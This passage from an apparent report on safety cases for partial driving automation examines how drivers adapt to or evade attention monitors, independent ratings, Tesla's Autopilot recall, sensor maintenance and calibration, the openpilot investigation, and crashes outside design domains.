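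These changes address both crashes, but the recommendations cover only new cars. A safety case for the Fords already on the road would still have to account for drivers whose quick glances keep the timer from running out.

### How drivers adapt to alerts

Drivers can learn a monitor's limits without setting out to cheat it. *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study by IIHS and MIT researchers, recorded 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The car's alerts began with a visual message, then added sounds, and ended with the car slowing down and locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

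Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of alerts that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that escalated further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In recordings around the milder alerts, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. After these alerts ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

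IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers learned when they needed to respond to alerts, and that some used this knowledge to continue distracting activities, pausing for quick movements to stop the alerts.

Alerts meant to return drivers' attention to the road could also briefly distract them from it. Drivers spent about 77% of their time looking at the road just before a first-stage alert but only 56% during it, because many looked at the central screen, where the message appeared. They looked back at the road soon afterwards.

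The researchers argue that if people can learn a system's limits so well, robust safeguards could teach them safer habits. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which offers some support for this. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and on one trip tried to switch Autopilot back on two seconds after losing it.

The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and lacked usable eye-glance data for about a third of the milder alerts. It also did not compare Autopilot with a car that had stricter monitoring. Still, its findings suggest that alert records could mislead a manufacturer that uses them as evidence of attention. Escalated alerts could become steadily less frequent, which would look like an improvement, while drivers spent more time with their eyes off the road.

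### Deliberate evasion

Well-known methods of deliberate evasion include using products or objects that imitate a hand on the wheel, obstructing the camera or the driver's face, and placing distractions where the camera cannot tell whether the driver is looking at them or at the road. Koopman thinks some people will inevitably try to fool these systems. He accepts that manufacturers can't prevent every sophisticated attempt, but argues that they should make reasonable efforts against the foreseeable ones, especially once they become widespread.

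The manufacturer's own software may also let drivers avoid monitoring without a device. In 2023, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath about recent changes to its driver monitoring. The agency had information suggesting that owners might be able to change a setting so that Autopilot ran for extended periods without prompting them to touch the wheel.

Because manufacturers can change monitoring remotely, evidence about it applies only to the software version tested. The Teslas in the month-long driving study ran 12 different software versions during the research. A looser monitoring threshold could reach every car in a fleet within weeks, so the manufacturer should review its safety case before releasing the update.

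Manufacturers usually test a driver monitor by asking volunteers to look away, let go of the wheel or hold a phone. The results can be a reasonable guide to how well the monitor detects honest lapses, provided the volunteers and conditions resemble real driving. They are much less useful for predicting how well it detects drivers who are trying to evade it, because those drivers look for behaviours that the engineers did not think to test.

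Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a monitor detects 95% of lapses in a trial. A driver then tries 20 ways to evade it, each with an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A driver who finds a working method can use it on every later trip and share it with other owners, and the detection rate for those who use it could fall from 95% to nearly zero.

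Test conditions can also be easier than everyday driving. Under IIHS's protocol, engineers test in daylight and good weather on straight, well-marked roads, and first adjust the seat and wheel so that the camera has a clear view of the driver. They run most tests three times and score the worst result. Repeatable tests need rules like these, but a monitor that fails at random in 5% of trials would still pass all three about 86% of the time.

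A manufacturer could get better evidence by paying people to try to defeat its monitor, much as software companies hire specialists to break into their systems. It would still need to look for new kinds of evasion after the car went on sale, since thousands of owners would try things that a small team had not.

### What independent ratings measure

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates 14 systems. Only Lexus's Teammate earned an acceptable rating, while two systems, from General Motors and Nissan, were marginal and the other 11 were poor. None met all the requirements for monitoring the driver's head, eyes and hands. Seven did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

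IIHS bases each system's overall rating on penalty points in seven categories, and a total above 49 makes the rating poor. A system can get up to 30 points each for inadequate driver monitoring, weak alerts and weak emergency procedures. It can get 50 for letting people use it without seat belts, automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which is enough for a poor rating even if its monitoring is excellent.

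IIHS rated both of Ford's systems poor overall, although they came very close to meeting the monitoring requirements and met all the alert requirements. It published the ratings, based on tests of a Mustang Mach-E, on 12 March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. The alert criteria measured how quickly a car responded to a driver who stayed disengaged, but didn't cover the repeated short glances that kept resetting Ford's timer.

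Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, does consider repeated glances. The comparison below uses NTSB's description of Euro NCAP's criteria.

| Behaviour | Ford's system in the 2024 crashes | IIHS criteria for top marks | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away continuously | First alert after 5 seconds | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
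| Repeated short glances away | No alert | Not covered | Detection after a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road needed to reset the timer | Usually 0.2 seconds | Not covered | 2 seconds |
| Using a phone | Not detected in the line of sight to the road | Alert when the hands hold a phone-sized object | Detection of a phone, including one in front of the driver |

Ford's logic would have let a driver look away for up to 29 seconds in a 30-second period without an alert, while Euro NCAP's limit is 10 seconds. The San Antonio driver probably exceeded that limit just before the crash, so a car that met the European criteria might well have warned him again. However, a two-second look at the road at the right moment would have restarted that car's count.

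NTSB notes that the magazine Consumer Reports also rates Level 2 systems and has reached different conclusions from IIHS about some of the same vehicles. A manufacturer that cites a good score should therefore explain which behaviours the test covered.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, covering every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged in its recall report that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. But it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*.

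The recall followed an investigation in which NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes where Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Many had other explanations, such as another driver's fault, or lacked enough information to assess. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of these. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those.

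In 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or began braking less than a second before impact. The agency found that drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria. This is strong evidence that the monitor classified inattentive drivers as attentive. It doesn't establish the probability that the monitor misses an inattentive driver, because the investigators studied crashes and not the occasions when a driver intervened successfully.

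NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because Autopilot combined weak driver monitoring with few restrictions on how people could use it.

Tesla's remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made Autopilot simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from motorways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising would lose access to automated steering.

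Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was enough. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, along with preliminary tests that raised concerns. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who find alerts annoying are the most likely to decline or undo a safeguard, so an optional remedy may miss the people it is meant for.

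In the agency's tests with the cabin camera obscured, investigators could not identify any difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The update did change how the alerts looked and what happened after repeated violations. The 20 crashes cannot be used to judge whether it helped without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

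By January 2026, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A safety case also needs evidence that the drivers of those cars became more attentive.

### The costs of stricter monitoring

A stricter monitor usually produces more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers are dangerously inattentive in 5 of every 100 minutes, and that a monitor catches 90% of those minutes but wrongly alerts in 5% of the other 95. It would give 4.5 correct alerts and 4.75 false ones, so more than half would be false even though the monitor was right about 95% of the time. Drivers who receive many false alerts may start to dismiss every alert.

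A car could monitor its driver better by combining gaze, hand contact and recent behaviour, and by allowing a longer glance at a mirror than at a phone. It could also start with a gentle alert, since a loud alarm may startle the driver into swerving or braking hard. But gentle alerts take time to escalate, and the driver may be looking away throughout.

Drivers' annoyance at lockouts may matter less than manufacturers fear. Fleet Management Weekly's *IIHS many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* (2022) reports that a slim majority of Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But after the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most people in the survey agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. People may be more tolerant of lockouts in a survey than on a long drive when one has just happened.

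If drivers annoyed by alerts stop using the automation and drive by hand, they may lose mostly convenience, because IIHS finds little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. The outcome is worse if they keep the automation on and buy a device to silence the alerts. A manufacturer that tightens its monitoring should therefore check whether evasion increases.

Some designs keep drivers involved while relying less on alerts. The NTSB cites research finding that letting drivers share the steering improves engagement but makes lane centring less precise. BlueCruise already allowed shared steering, but neither driver was steering before the 2024 crashes, so shared steering can't replace monitoring.

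Privacy is a more serious objection to a camera that watches the driver on every trip. The car can analyse the images itself without sending video to the manufacturer. Ford's monitoring module was designed to save only a few seconds of gaze data and a single photograph of the driver when an event such as a crash triggered it. However, Ford also collected data from its cars remotely, including alerts about looking away. Drivers had to consent to data sharing before first using BlueCruise, though owners could later opt out and keep the feature.

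Keeping less data protects drivers' privacy but makes evasion harder to study. Five seconds of records can show what a driver did just before a crash, but not whether the driver had been evading the monitor for months. A manufacturer could collect counts of alerts and glances without video, and ask a smaller group of volunteers to share more. Drivers who evade the monitor are probably the least likely to volunteer, so estimates of evasion based on the volunteers would tend to be too low.

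## Poor maintenance, faulty repair and owner modification

Even an attentive driver can face failures that the manufacturer never planned for, because the car may no longer match those the manufacturer tested. Lenses get dirty, windscreens crack, tyres wear down and owners skip software updates. A manufacturer's evidence about how and how often its automation fails normally comes from cars in good condition. That evidence applies to a ten-year-old car with a replacement windscreen only if someone has kept the car close to its original condition.

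### Dirty and misaligned sensors

Dirt on a camera or radar mainly makes automation failures more frequent, because the car detects lane markings and vehicles later or misses them, much as it might in fog. A thin film may be more dangerous than a thick layer of mud. Software can recognise a fully blocked lens and switch the feature off, but a film that blurs distant lights can leave the automation running with a shorter detection range and no warning on the dashboard.

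NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in reduced visibility. It had counted nine crashes, one fatal, when it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. The agency is now examining Tesla's updated software for detecting degraded visibility, including what it can detect and how it alerts the driver (NHTSA, 2026). The inquiry concerns conditions on the road, but a car needs the same kind of self-check to detect a lens that its owner has left dirty.

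A camera misaligned sideways by an angle θ misplaces an object at distance d by d × tan θ. A misalignment of 1 degree shifts an object 100 metres away by about 1.75 metres, roughly half a lane.

Lanes in the Philadelphia work zone were 11 feet (3.35 metres) wide. With this error, a car in the middle of the lane to the left could appear just inside the automated car's lane, 1.6 metres from the centre of its path, and the automation might brake for it. The same error would make a stopped car directly ahead appear just outside the lane, where the automation might ignore it. The error shrinks to 35 centimetres at 20 metres, but a car at 70 mph covers 20 metres in about 0.6 seconds.

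A camera that has tipped up or down can lead to wrong distance estimates. One simple method estimates the distance to a vehicle from the angle between the horizon and the point where its tyres touch the road. On a flat road, the distance is the camera's height divided by the tangent of that angle. If the camera is 1.3 metres up and the vehicle is 50 metres ahead, the angle is about 1.5 degrees. If the camera tilts by half a degree, software that doesn't correct for it would calculate either 37 or 75 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. The car would brake too early with the shorter estimate and too late with the longer one.

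These are worst cases, since a car can compare its camera with its radar and correct small errors as it drives. But the failures that remain will be unfamiliar to the supervisor. An owner who has passed hundreds of lorries without trouble has no reason to expect that a windscreen replaced last week will make the car brake for the next one.

### What owners report after repairs

Carmakers require calibration whenever a repairer refits or replaces a sensor, and a new windscreen often makes calibration necessary too. In IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023), about half of nearly 500 owners who had had a crash avoidance feature repaired reported problems with it afterwards. The share was about two-thirds when the repair involved a new windscreen and nearly three-quarters when it followed crash damage. The survey covered front crash prevention, blind spot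 detection and driver assistance cameras. It did not cover Level 2 features as such, but these often depend on the same sensors.

About two-thirds of the owners said the job had included calibration, and these owners reported more problems than the rest. IIHS takes this as a sign that repairers are struggling with calibration, which can require a large space, special training, expensive equipment and software that changes often. Another possible explanation is that cars that need calibration had worse damage to begin with. *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, partly separates the two explanations. It found that among repairs for vehicle damage, problems were especially likely if the repairer had calibrated the feature. About half of the owners in that group said the problems persisted.

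More owners had problems after repairs by independent repairers than after repairs by dealers, although both calibrated at similar rates. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a car is working properly just because an invoice lists a calibration. Most repairers explained why the repair was needed, but Mueller and colleagues found that fewer than half of owners completely understood the explanation.

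The survey can't show how common these faults are on the road because, according to Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist*, it relied on owners' own accounts. Most of the more than 3,000 people IIHS contacted had never needed such a repair, and some of the reported problems may have been harmless, such as a stray warning light. But owners can report only the faults they notice, and a camera misaligned by half a degree may give no sign until the car responds incorrectly to a stopped vehicle.

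Owners who pay for a new windscreen themselves may choose a repairer who skips calibration because it costs less. A simple replacement can cost as little as $250, but insurance data show that cars with front crash prevention are much more likely to have glass claims of $1,000 or more, probably in large part because of calibration.

### Worn tyres and brakes

Worn tyres and brakes make it harder to recover from a hazard because the car needs more room to stop or swerve, whether a person or the software is in control. The automation can still detect the hazard.

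In Philadelphia, the stopped car would have been visible from at least 524 feet with an unobstructed view. A car travelling at 71 mph that can brake at 0.7 g stops in about 240 feet, which leaves its driver 2.7 seconds to notice the hazard and react. If worn tyres on a wet road allowed only 0.5 g, the car would need about 340 feet and the driver would have 1.8 seconds. A driver who began braking 240 feet away, the last safe point on good tyres, would then hit the stopped car at about 38 mph.

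Worn tyres matter less when the hazard is visible from further away. In San Antonio, where the view was clear for 1,300 feet, the same loss of grip would reduce the time available from about 9.4 seconds to 8.5. These calculations are only illustrations, since neither Ford is known to have had worn-out tyres or brakes.

Automatic emergency braking has the same weakness. It waits until a collision is close, to avoid braking unnecessarily. The latest safe moment to brake depends on how quickly the car can slow down, so software that assumes good tyres may brake too late on bald ones.

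### Recalls and software updates

An owner who ignores a recall leaves a known fault in the car, so failures continue at a rate the manufacturer or regulator has already judged unacceptable. Recall completion depends heavily on how the remedy reaches the car. Tesla sent its 2023 Autopilot remedy over the air, and it reached nearly 99% of the cars. A recall that requires a new part depends on the owner making an appointment, and manufacturers can lose track of old cars that have changed hands. According to the NTSB, the 1999 Honda hit in San Antonio had an airbag recall outstanding since January 2020, four years before the crash.

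Updates that aren't part of a recall can leave a fleet running many versions of the software. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash was still running its factory-installed version, although NTSB did not connect this with the crash. Some cars may also be unable to run a newer version. In its inquiry into Full Self-Driving, NHTSA is gathering information on which Teslas are compatible with the updated visibility software and how far the company has got in installing it.

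Even a fully installed remedy may not work. In November 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, finished updating the software on every car affected by a fault that let them pass stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA began reviewing the remedy, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The update may still have helped, because the number of incidents also depends on how much the cars drove before and after it.

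Technicians can also complete a recall repair without fixing the fault. NHTSA is reviewing Ford's 2024 recall of Maverick pickups, whose rear-view cameras could freeze, after five owners complained that the repair had not stopped the freezing.

### Who inspects the car

Staff on a test programme can inspect each car before every trip, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. Engineers can record which software each car runs, when they last calibrated its sensors and who approved each change. If a stone cracks a windscreen, they can keep the car in the depot until they have checked the camera.

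Private cars get much less attention. European Union rules require a first roadworthiness test within four years and then at least one every two years. The tests focus on parts such as brakes, steering, tyres and lights. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed annual tests for cars more than ten years old, along with new checks on electronic safety systems. The United States has no national inspection requirement for private cars. Texas, where the San Antonio crash happened, stopped requiring safety inspections for most of them in January 2025.

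How often a car is tested matters as much as what the test covers. If a fault appears at a random time between two tests that are two years apart, it will last a year on average before a tester can find it. Annual tests would cut that average to six months, and a check before every trip could find the fault the same day.

The proposed electronic checks would probably catch faults that the car has already detected and stored as codes. But a misaligned camera that still gives a clear picture may not have produced a code. To find that fault, a tester would need to measure the camera against a known target, which takes much of the same space, equipment and training that repair shops already struggle to provide.

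### Modified cars and the openpilot investigation

Configuration control means knowing exactly which hardware and software a system contains and assessing each change before it goes into use. Owners can break this control by buying and fitting ordinary parts. In the distance calculation above, raising the suspension by 10 centimetres without updating the software to match would make a vehicle 50 metres away appear to be 46 metres away. A bull bar may block the radar, and larger wheels can change how the car brakes and steers.

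A more drastic modification replaces the driving software. The American company comma.ai sells a device that owners fit to their cars, and its openpilot software then controls steering and speed. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), the device works with more than 325 car models and includes a camera that checks whether the driver is distracted or drowsy. The software is open source, so anyone can publish a modified version, known as a fork.

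NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation (PE26007) into comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026. It covers an estimated 30,000 devices and five crashes in which cars with openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that two of the crashes killed three people and four of the five injured 11 others. The agency has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early review suggests that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

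One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two people in the Toyota's back seats died. Infobae reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. According to Lambert, comma.ai wrote in its crash report to NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software. Neither the company nor its founder, George Hotz, answered requests for comment on the investigation.

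The company has a reasonable point if the fork caused the crash, since it didn't write the changes. It also warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the cruise control, and it tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times. However, the warning doesn't make drivers better at spotting stationary vehicles, and the company advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have". It published the code for anyone to modify, so it could easily foresee that people would run forks on its devices.

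NHTSA had raised a similar concern ten years earlier. In an October 2016 letter to comma.ai, published by The Robot Report, the agency warned that some drivers would very probably use an earlier device, the Comma One, beyond its intended purpose. It said that the company could not simply assert that the driver remained responsible. The company dropped the device the next day, as Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported. Hotz later released the software as open source.

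NHTSA's investigation is at an early stage. The agency has not determined that the product is defective, and it still has to establish which hardware and software each car was running. Without knowing how many miles the 30,000 devices have covered, nobody can tell whether five crashes is more or fewer than expected from the carmakers' own systems, which also hit stopped vehicles.

Even so, the case shows how a modification can leave a car without a valid safety case. Toyota's evidence about its own driver assistance doesn't cover a RAV4 that runs someone else's. Evidence about the official openpilot doesn't automatically apply to a fork, which can change how hard the car brakes or when it alerts the driver. A modified car may also still use parts of the original system. Castillo (2026) recalls in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* that Rivian owners reported early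 on that openpilot relied on the car's own radar to keep its distance, though he has not confirmed that current versions do. If they do, a fault in the radar could affect software that Rivian never tested with it.

A carmaker could make its cars reject steering commands from unapproved devices. This would restore some of its control over the cars' configuration, but it would also lock out careful users, and researchers such as Wang and Zhou, who relied on openpilot for their data.

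### What the car could check for itself

A car could refuse to start the automation when its sensors, brakes or software may be faulty. IIHS recommends systems that diagnose their own faults and alert the driver or technician, and warning lights prompted some owners in its survey to seek a repair. The check should run before a trip wherever possible, because a car that switches the automation off at 70 mph hands control to a driver who may not be ready.

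Self-checks cover only the faults that engineers thought to look for, so a camera can pass them even when the software fails to recognise what is ahead. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's readings for a blocked camera were normal, yet the camera did not detect the stopped car as a threat.

Airlines decide which faults matter with a minimum equipment list. This sets out which items may be out of order when an aircraft takes off, and under what restrictions. A list for a Level 2 car might look like this:

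| Item | What the car could check | Response to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera and radar | Blockage, and whether the two agree on where vehicles are | Block the automation until someone cleans or recalibrates the sensor |
| Brakes | Fault codes and, on some cars, pad wear | Block the automation |
| Tyres | Pressure, but usually not tread depth | Lower the maximum speed, or block the automation if pressure is very low |
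| Driver-facing camera | Blockage, or no visible face | Block hands-free driving |
| Software | Version and open recalls | Block the automation if the recall affects it, the steering or the brakes |

The gaps in the middle column are a reason to keep human inspections. A car that can't measure its tread depth could prompt the owner to enter a workshop's reading once a year, and limit the automation if none is entered. But owners could enter false readings, just as some get around driver monitoring.

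Blocking the automation while a recall is open would give owners a strong reason to get the repair done. Doing this for every recall would be hard to justify, because some faults, such as a defective airbag, don't affect how well the car steers. It would also penalize owners when the manufacturer has announced a recall but has no parts yet. If the fault makes the automation dangerous, though, switching it off is even more important when no repair is available.

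Manufacturers should be more reluctant to disable emergency braking than lane centring. Drivers can steer by hand without lane centring, but they have no substitute for automatic braking if they look away at the wrong moment. According to IIHS, automatic braking cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by half. However, both features may depend on the same camera, so the manufacturer needs tests that show how much camera misalignment the braking can tolerate before it does more harm than good.

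### Why there is little crash evidence

Very few crash investigations have linked harm in a partially automated car to poor maintenance. The NTSB ruled out the mechanical condition of the Fords as a factor in both 2024 crashes. Neither car had an unrepaired recall, and both had the latest available maps.

Insurance claims provide the best evidence that the risk is low. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, found that crash avoidance systems from Subaru and Honda reduced claims by about as much in cars more than five years old as in newer ones. If dirt, wear and bad repairs were disabling many of these systems, the reduction should have been smaller in the older cars. The finding covers two brands and older kinds of assistance, but it suggests that ordinary ageing has a small effect on average.

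A fleet's average crash rate can hide a serious problem in a small group of cars. If 1% of cars had a misaligned camera that tripled their crash rate, the fleet's rate would rise by only 2%. A study of insurance claims could easily miss that increase.

Investigators would often miss it too. Police officers don't measure camera angles at the roadside, and a frontal crash can destroy the evidence by moving the sensors. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the Ford's sensors detected saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The NTSB could rule out mechanical defects, but nobody can check how well the sensors were working without that record. Manufacturers may also hear of a crash too late to preserve data. Ford learned of this one two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated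 Driving Systems*.

The lack of recorded crashes is therefore weak evidence that badly repaired cars are safe. A manufacturer could learn more by measuring sensor alignment on a random sample of older cars when they come in for servicing, including cars that independent shops have repaired. It could then test the automation with the misalignments it found. It could also store the software version and last calibration date with each crash record.

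## Driving outside the conditions the system was designed for

Even a well-maintained car can fail in unfamiliar ways on roads or in weather that its designers did not plan for. A manufacturer's evidence about failures applies inside the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for. Outside it, neither the manufacturer nor the supervisor has much basis for predicting how often the automation will fail, or how.

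### How a manufacturer specifies a domain

A domain combines several kinds of condition, and each can exclude hazards that the automation may handle badly:

- Road type: a motorway with entrance and exit ramps has no cross traffic, traffic lights or driveways, and few pedestrians.
- Speed: a faster car has to detect hazards from further away.
- Lanes: the camera needs visible markings, and narrow lanes or tight bends leave less room for steering errors.
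- Weather and light: fog, dust, glare and darkness shorten the distance at which a camera can detect a vehicle.
- Temporary changes: work zones and crash scenes can close or move lanes that the map shows as open.

These conditions interact. A car might cope with rain, darkness or worn lane markings separately but fail when it meets all three at once. Even if engineers divide each of the five conditions into only three grades, they must consider 3^5, or 243, combinations.

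Ford's BlueCruise has two modes, each designed for different conditions. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the report on the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, describes the rules below, which applied to the 2022 Mustang Mach-E.

| Condition | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Approved, mapped highways only | No restriction on road type |
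| Maximum cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| Lanes | Visible markings on both sides, with limits on width and curvature | Visible markings on both sides, with limits on width and curvature |
| Work zones | No automatic restriction, though closed or narrowed lanes usually end hands-free driving | No automatic restriction |
| Monitoring | Driver's gaze | Driver's gaze and steering force |

Ford restricts its system to approved highways, which it calls Blue Zones. They have ramps instead of junctions, and a supplier has mapped them in detail. The NTSB praised the restriction, known as geofencing, because it doesn't rely on the driver to obey a rule.

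The hands-required mode is much less restrictive and works up to 113 mph. If a driver using the hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, BlueCruise changes to the hands-required mode and keeps steering. The camera still monitors the driver's gaze, but the car doesn't warn about missing steering input until 15 seconds have passed. At 113 mph, it travels nearly half a mile in that time. NTSB called the 113 mph limit "clearly excessive" because it is far beyond what automatic emergency braking can handle.

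The automation may be unable to handle some conditions inside its domain. Both 2024 crashes happened on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving, at speeds where its cruise control was designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles. The Philadelphia work zone had narrowed lanes and limited shoulders, but the lanes were still wide enough for BlueCruise. The driver there was also speeding, and BlueCruise did not lower its maximum allowed speed for the work zone.

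A manufacturer needs test results from the limits of the conditions the system was designed for, as well as from typical conditions. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has tested how cars using adaptive cruise control at up to 130 km/h (about 81 mph) respond to a stationary vehicle. Results like these could help a manufacturer justify the system's speed limit or show that it should be lower.

### Why evidence from inside the domain does not carry over

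If a car drives a million miles without an automation failure, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3 per million miles, with 95% confidence, provided that future driving resembles the test. If only 1,000 of those miles were in fog, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 3 failures per 1,000 miles of fog, which is a thousand times higher. If none of the miles were in fog, the test gives no upper limit on the failure rate in fog.

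A small amount of driving outside the domain can account for most of the total risk. As an invented example, suppose a feature fails once in 10,000 miles inside its domain and once in 100 miles outside it. If owners drive 2% of their miles outside, a million miles produce 98 failures inside and 200 outside. A supervisor who misses 1% of failures both inside and outside the domain would have about 3 harmful failures per million miles, compared with 1 if the car had stayed inside.

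Failures outside the domain can also be harder to correct. A car travelling at 60 mph and braking at 0.7 g needs about 172 feet to stop. If fog limits the view to 200 feet, a supervisor watching the road would have about 0.3 seconds to react to a stopped vehicle. At 45 mph, the supervisor would have about 1.6 seconds. The supervisor's best chance of preventing the crash is to notice earlier that the car has not slowed down for the fog.

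Driving outside the conditions the system was designed for can make the failure-profile claim false even when the attention and competence claims remain true. An attentive, skilled driver can't compensate for a failure that leaves no time to act, and can't realistically catch every failure on a road where the car fails every few minutes.

### How a car ends up outside its domain

The simplest way for a car to end up outside its design conditions is for the driver to switch the feature on in the wrong place. Some drivers don't understand which conditions the feature was designed for. Others, Koopman suggests, assume that a feature with a reputation for being extremely safe would refuse to work where it was unsafe. This is a reasonable inference, since a phone without a signal, for example, does not appear to place a call. When the automation switches on, a driver may take that as confirmation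 that the road is suitable.

A car can also leave the domain partway through a trip, by driving into a fog bank or turning towards a low sun. The driver has done nothing new, so he or she never has to decide whether to use the feature in the changed conditions. Temporary closures have the same effect on a road that was suitable an hour earlier.

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a possible example from 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove past the cones and flares closing a motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, so the crash may not have been an automation failure.

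Other boundaries are matters of degree, such as how worn the lane markings can be, and conditions can hover around them. If the feature switched off at one level of fog and became available again as soon as the fog thinned slightly, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the feature off until visibility is well above the level at which it switched off.

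Finally, drivers may knowingly leave the domain because doing so has worked before. Koopman notes that success outside the domain can persuade them that the manufacturer's description is too cautious, but personal experience is weak evidence of that. If a feature caused a dangerous situation on 3% of drives along a country road, a driver would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 drives without one. Among thousands of such drivers, many would have had no dangerous situations and would feel sure that the road was safe.

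### Three crashes in Florida

Three fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show what can happen when a manufacturer leaves the choice of road to the driver.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across a divided highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The road had junctions where vehicles could cross, and the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The driver could still use Autopilot there. The NTSB reported that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time.

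The lorry driver failed to give way, and the Tesla driver had enough time to see the lorry and brake. But this hazard would not have arisen on a motorway without junctions. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers with Level 2 systems add safeguards to stop drivers from using the systems in conditions they were not designed for.

On 1 March 2019, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach. A lorry pulled out across a highway, and a Tesla Model 3 travelling at about 68 mph went underneath its trailer, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot only about 10 seconds earlier, so he can't have been lulled by a long automated stretch just before the crash, although he may have learned to trust the system on earlier trips.

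The NTSB again blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also found that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions had contributed to the crash. Tesla had told investigators that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This is consistent with SAE's definition of Level 2, but it leaves the safety case incomplete, because the manufacturer can't provide evidence about the failure rate in every environment its customers might choose.

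The third crash happened in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

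Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The road in Key Largo ended at a junction, which a car on a controlled-access highway would not meet. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control.

Tesla's defence has some merit, since even a car designed to stop at junctions might not brake while its driver is pressing the accelerator. An automatic road restriction could have prevented the crash only by changing McGee's behaviour. If the car had not steered for him on that road, he might have been less willing to look away to find a phone. He might still have looked away, since people also reach for phones in ordinary cars.

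In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

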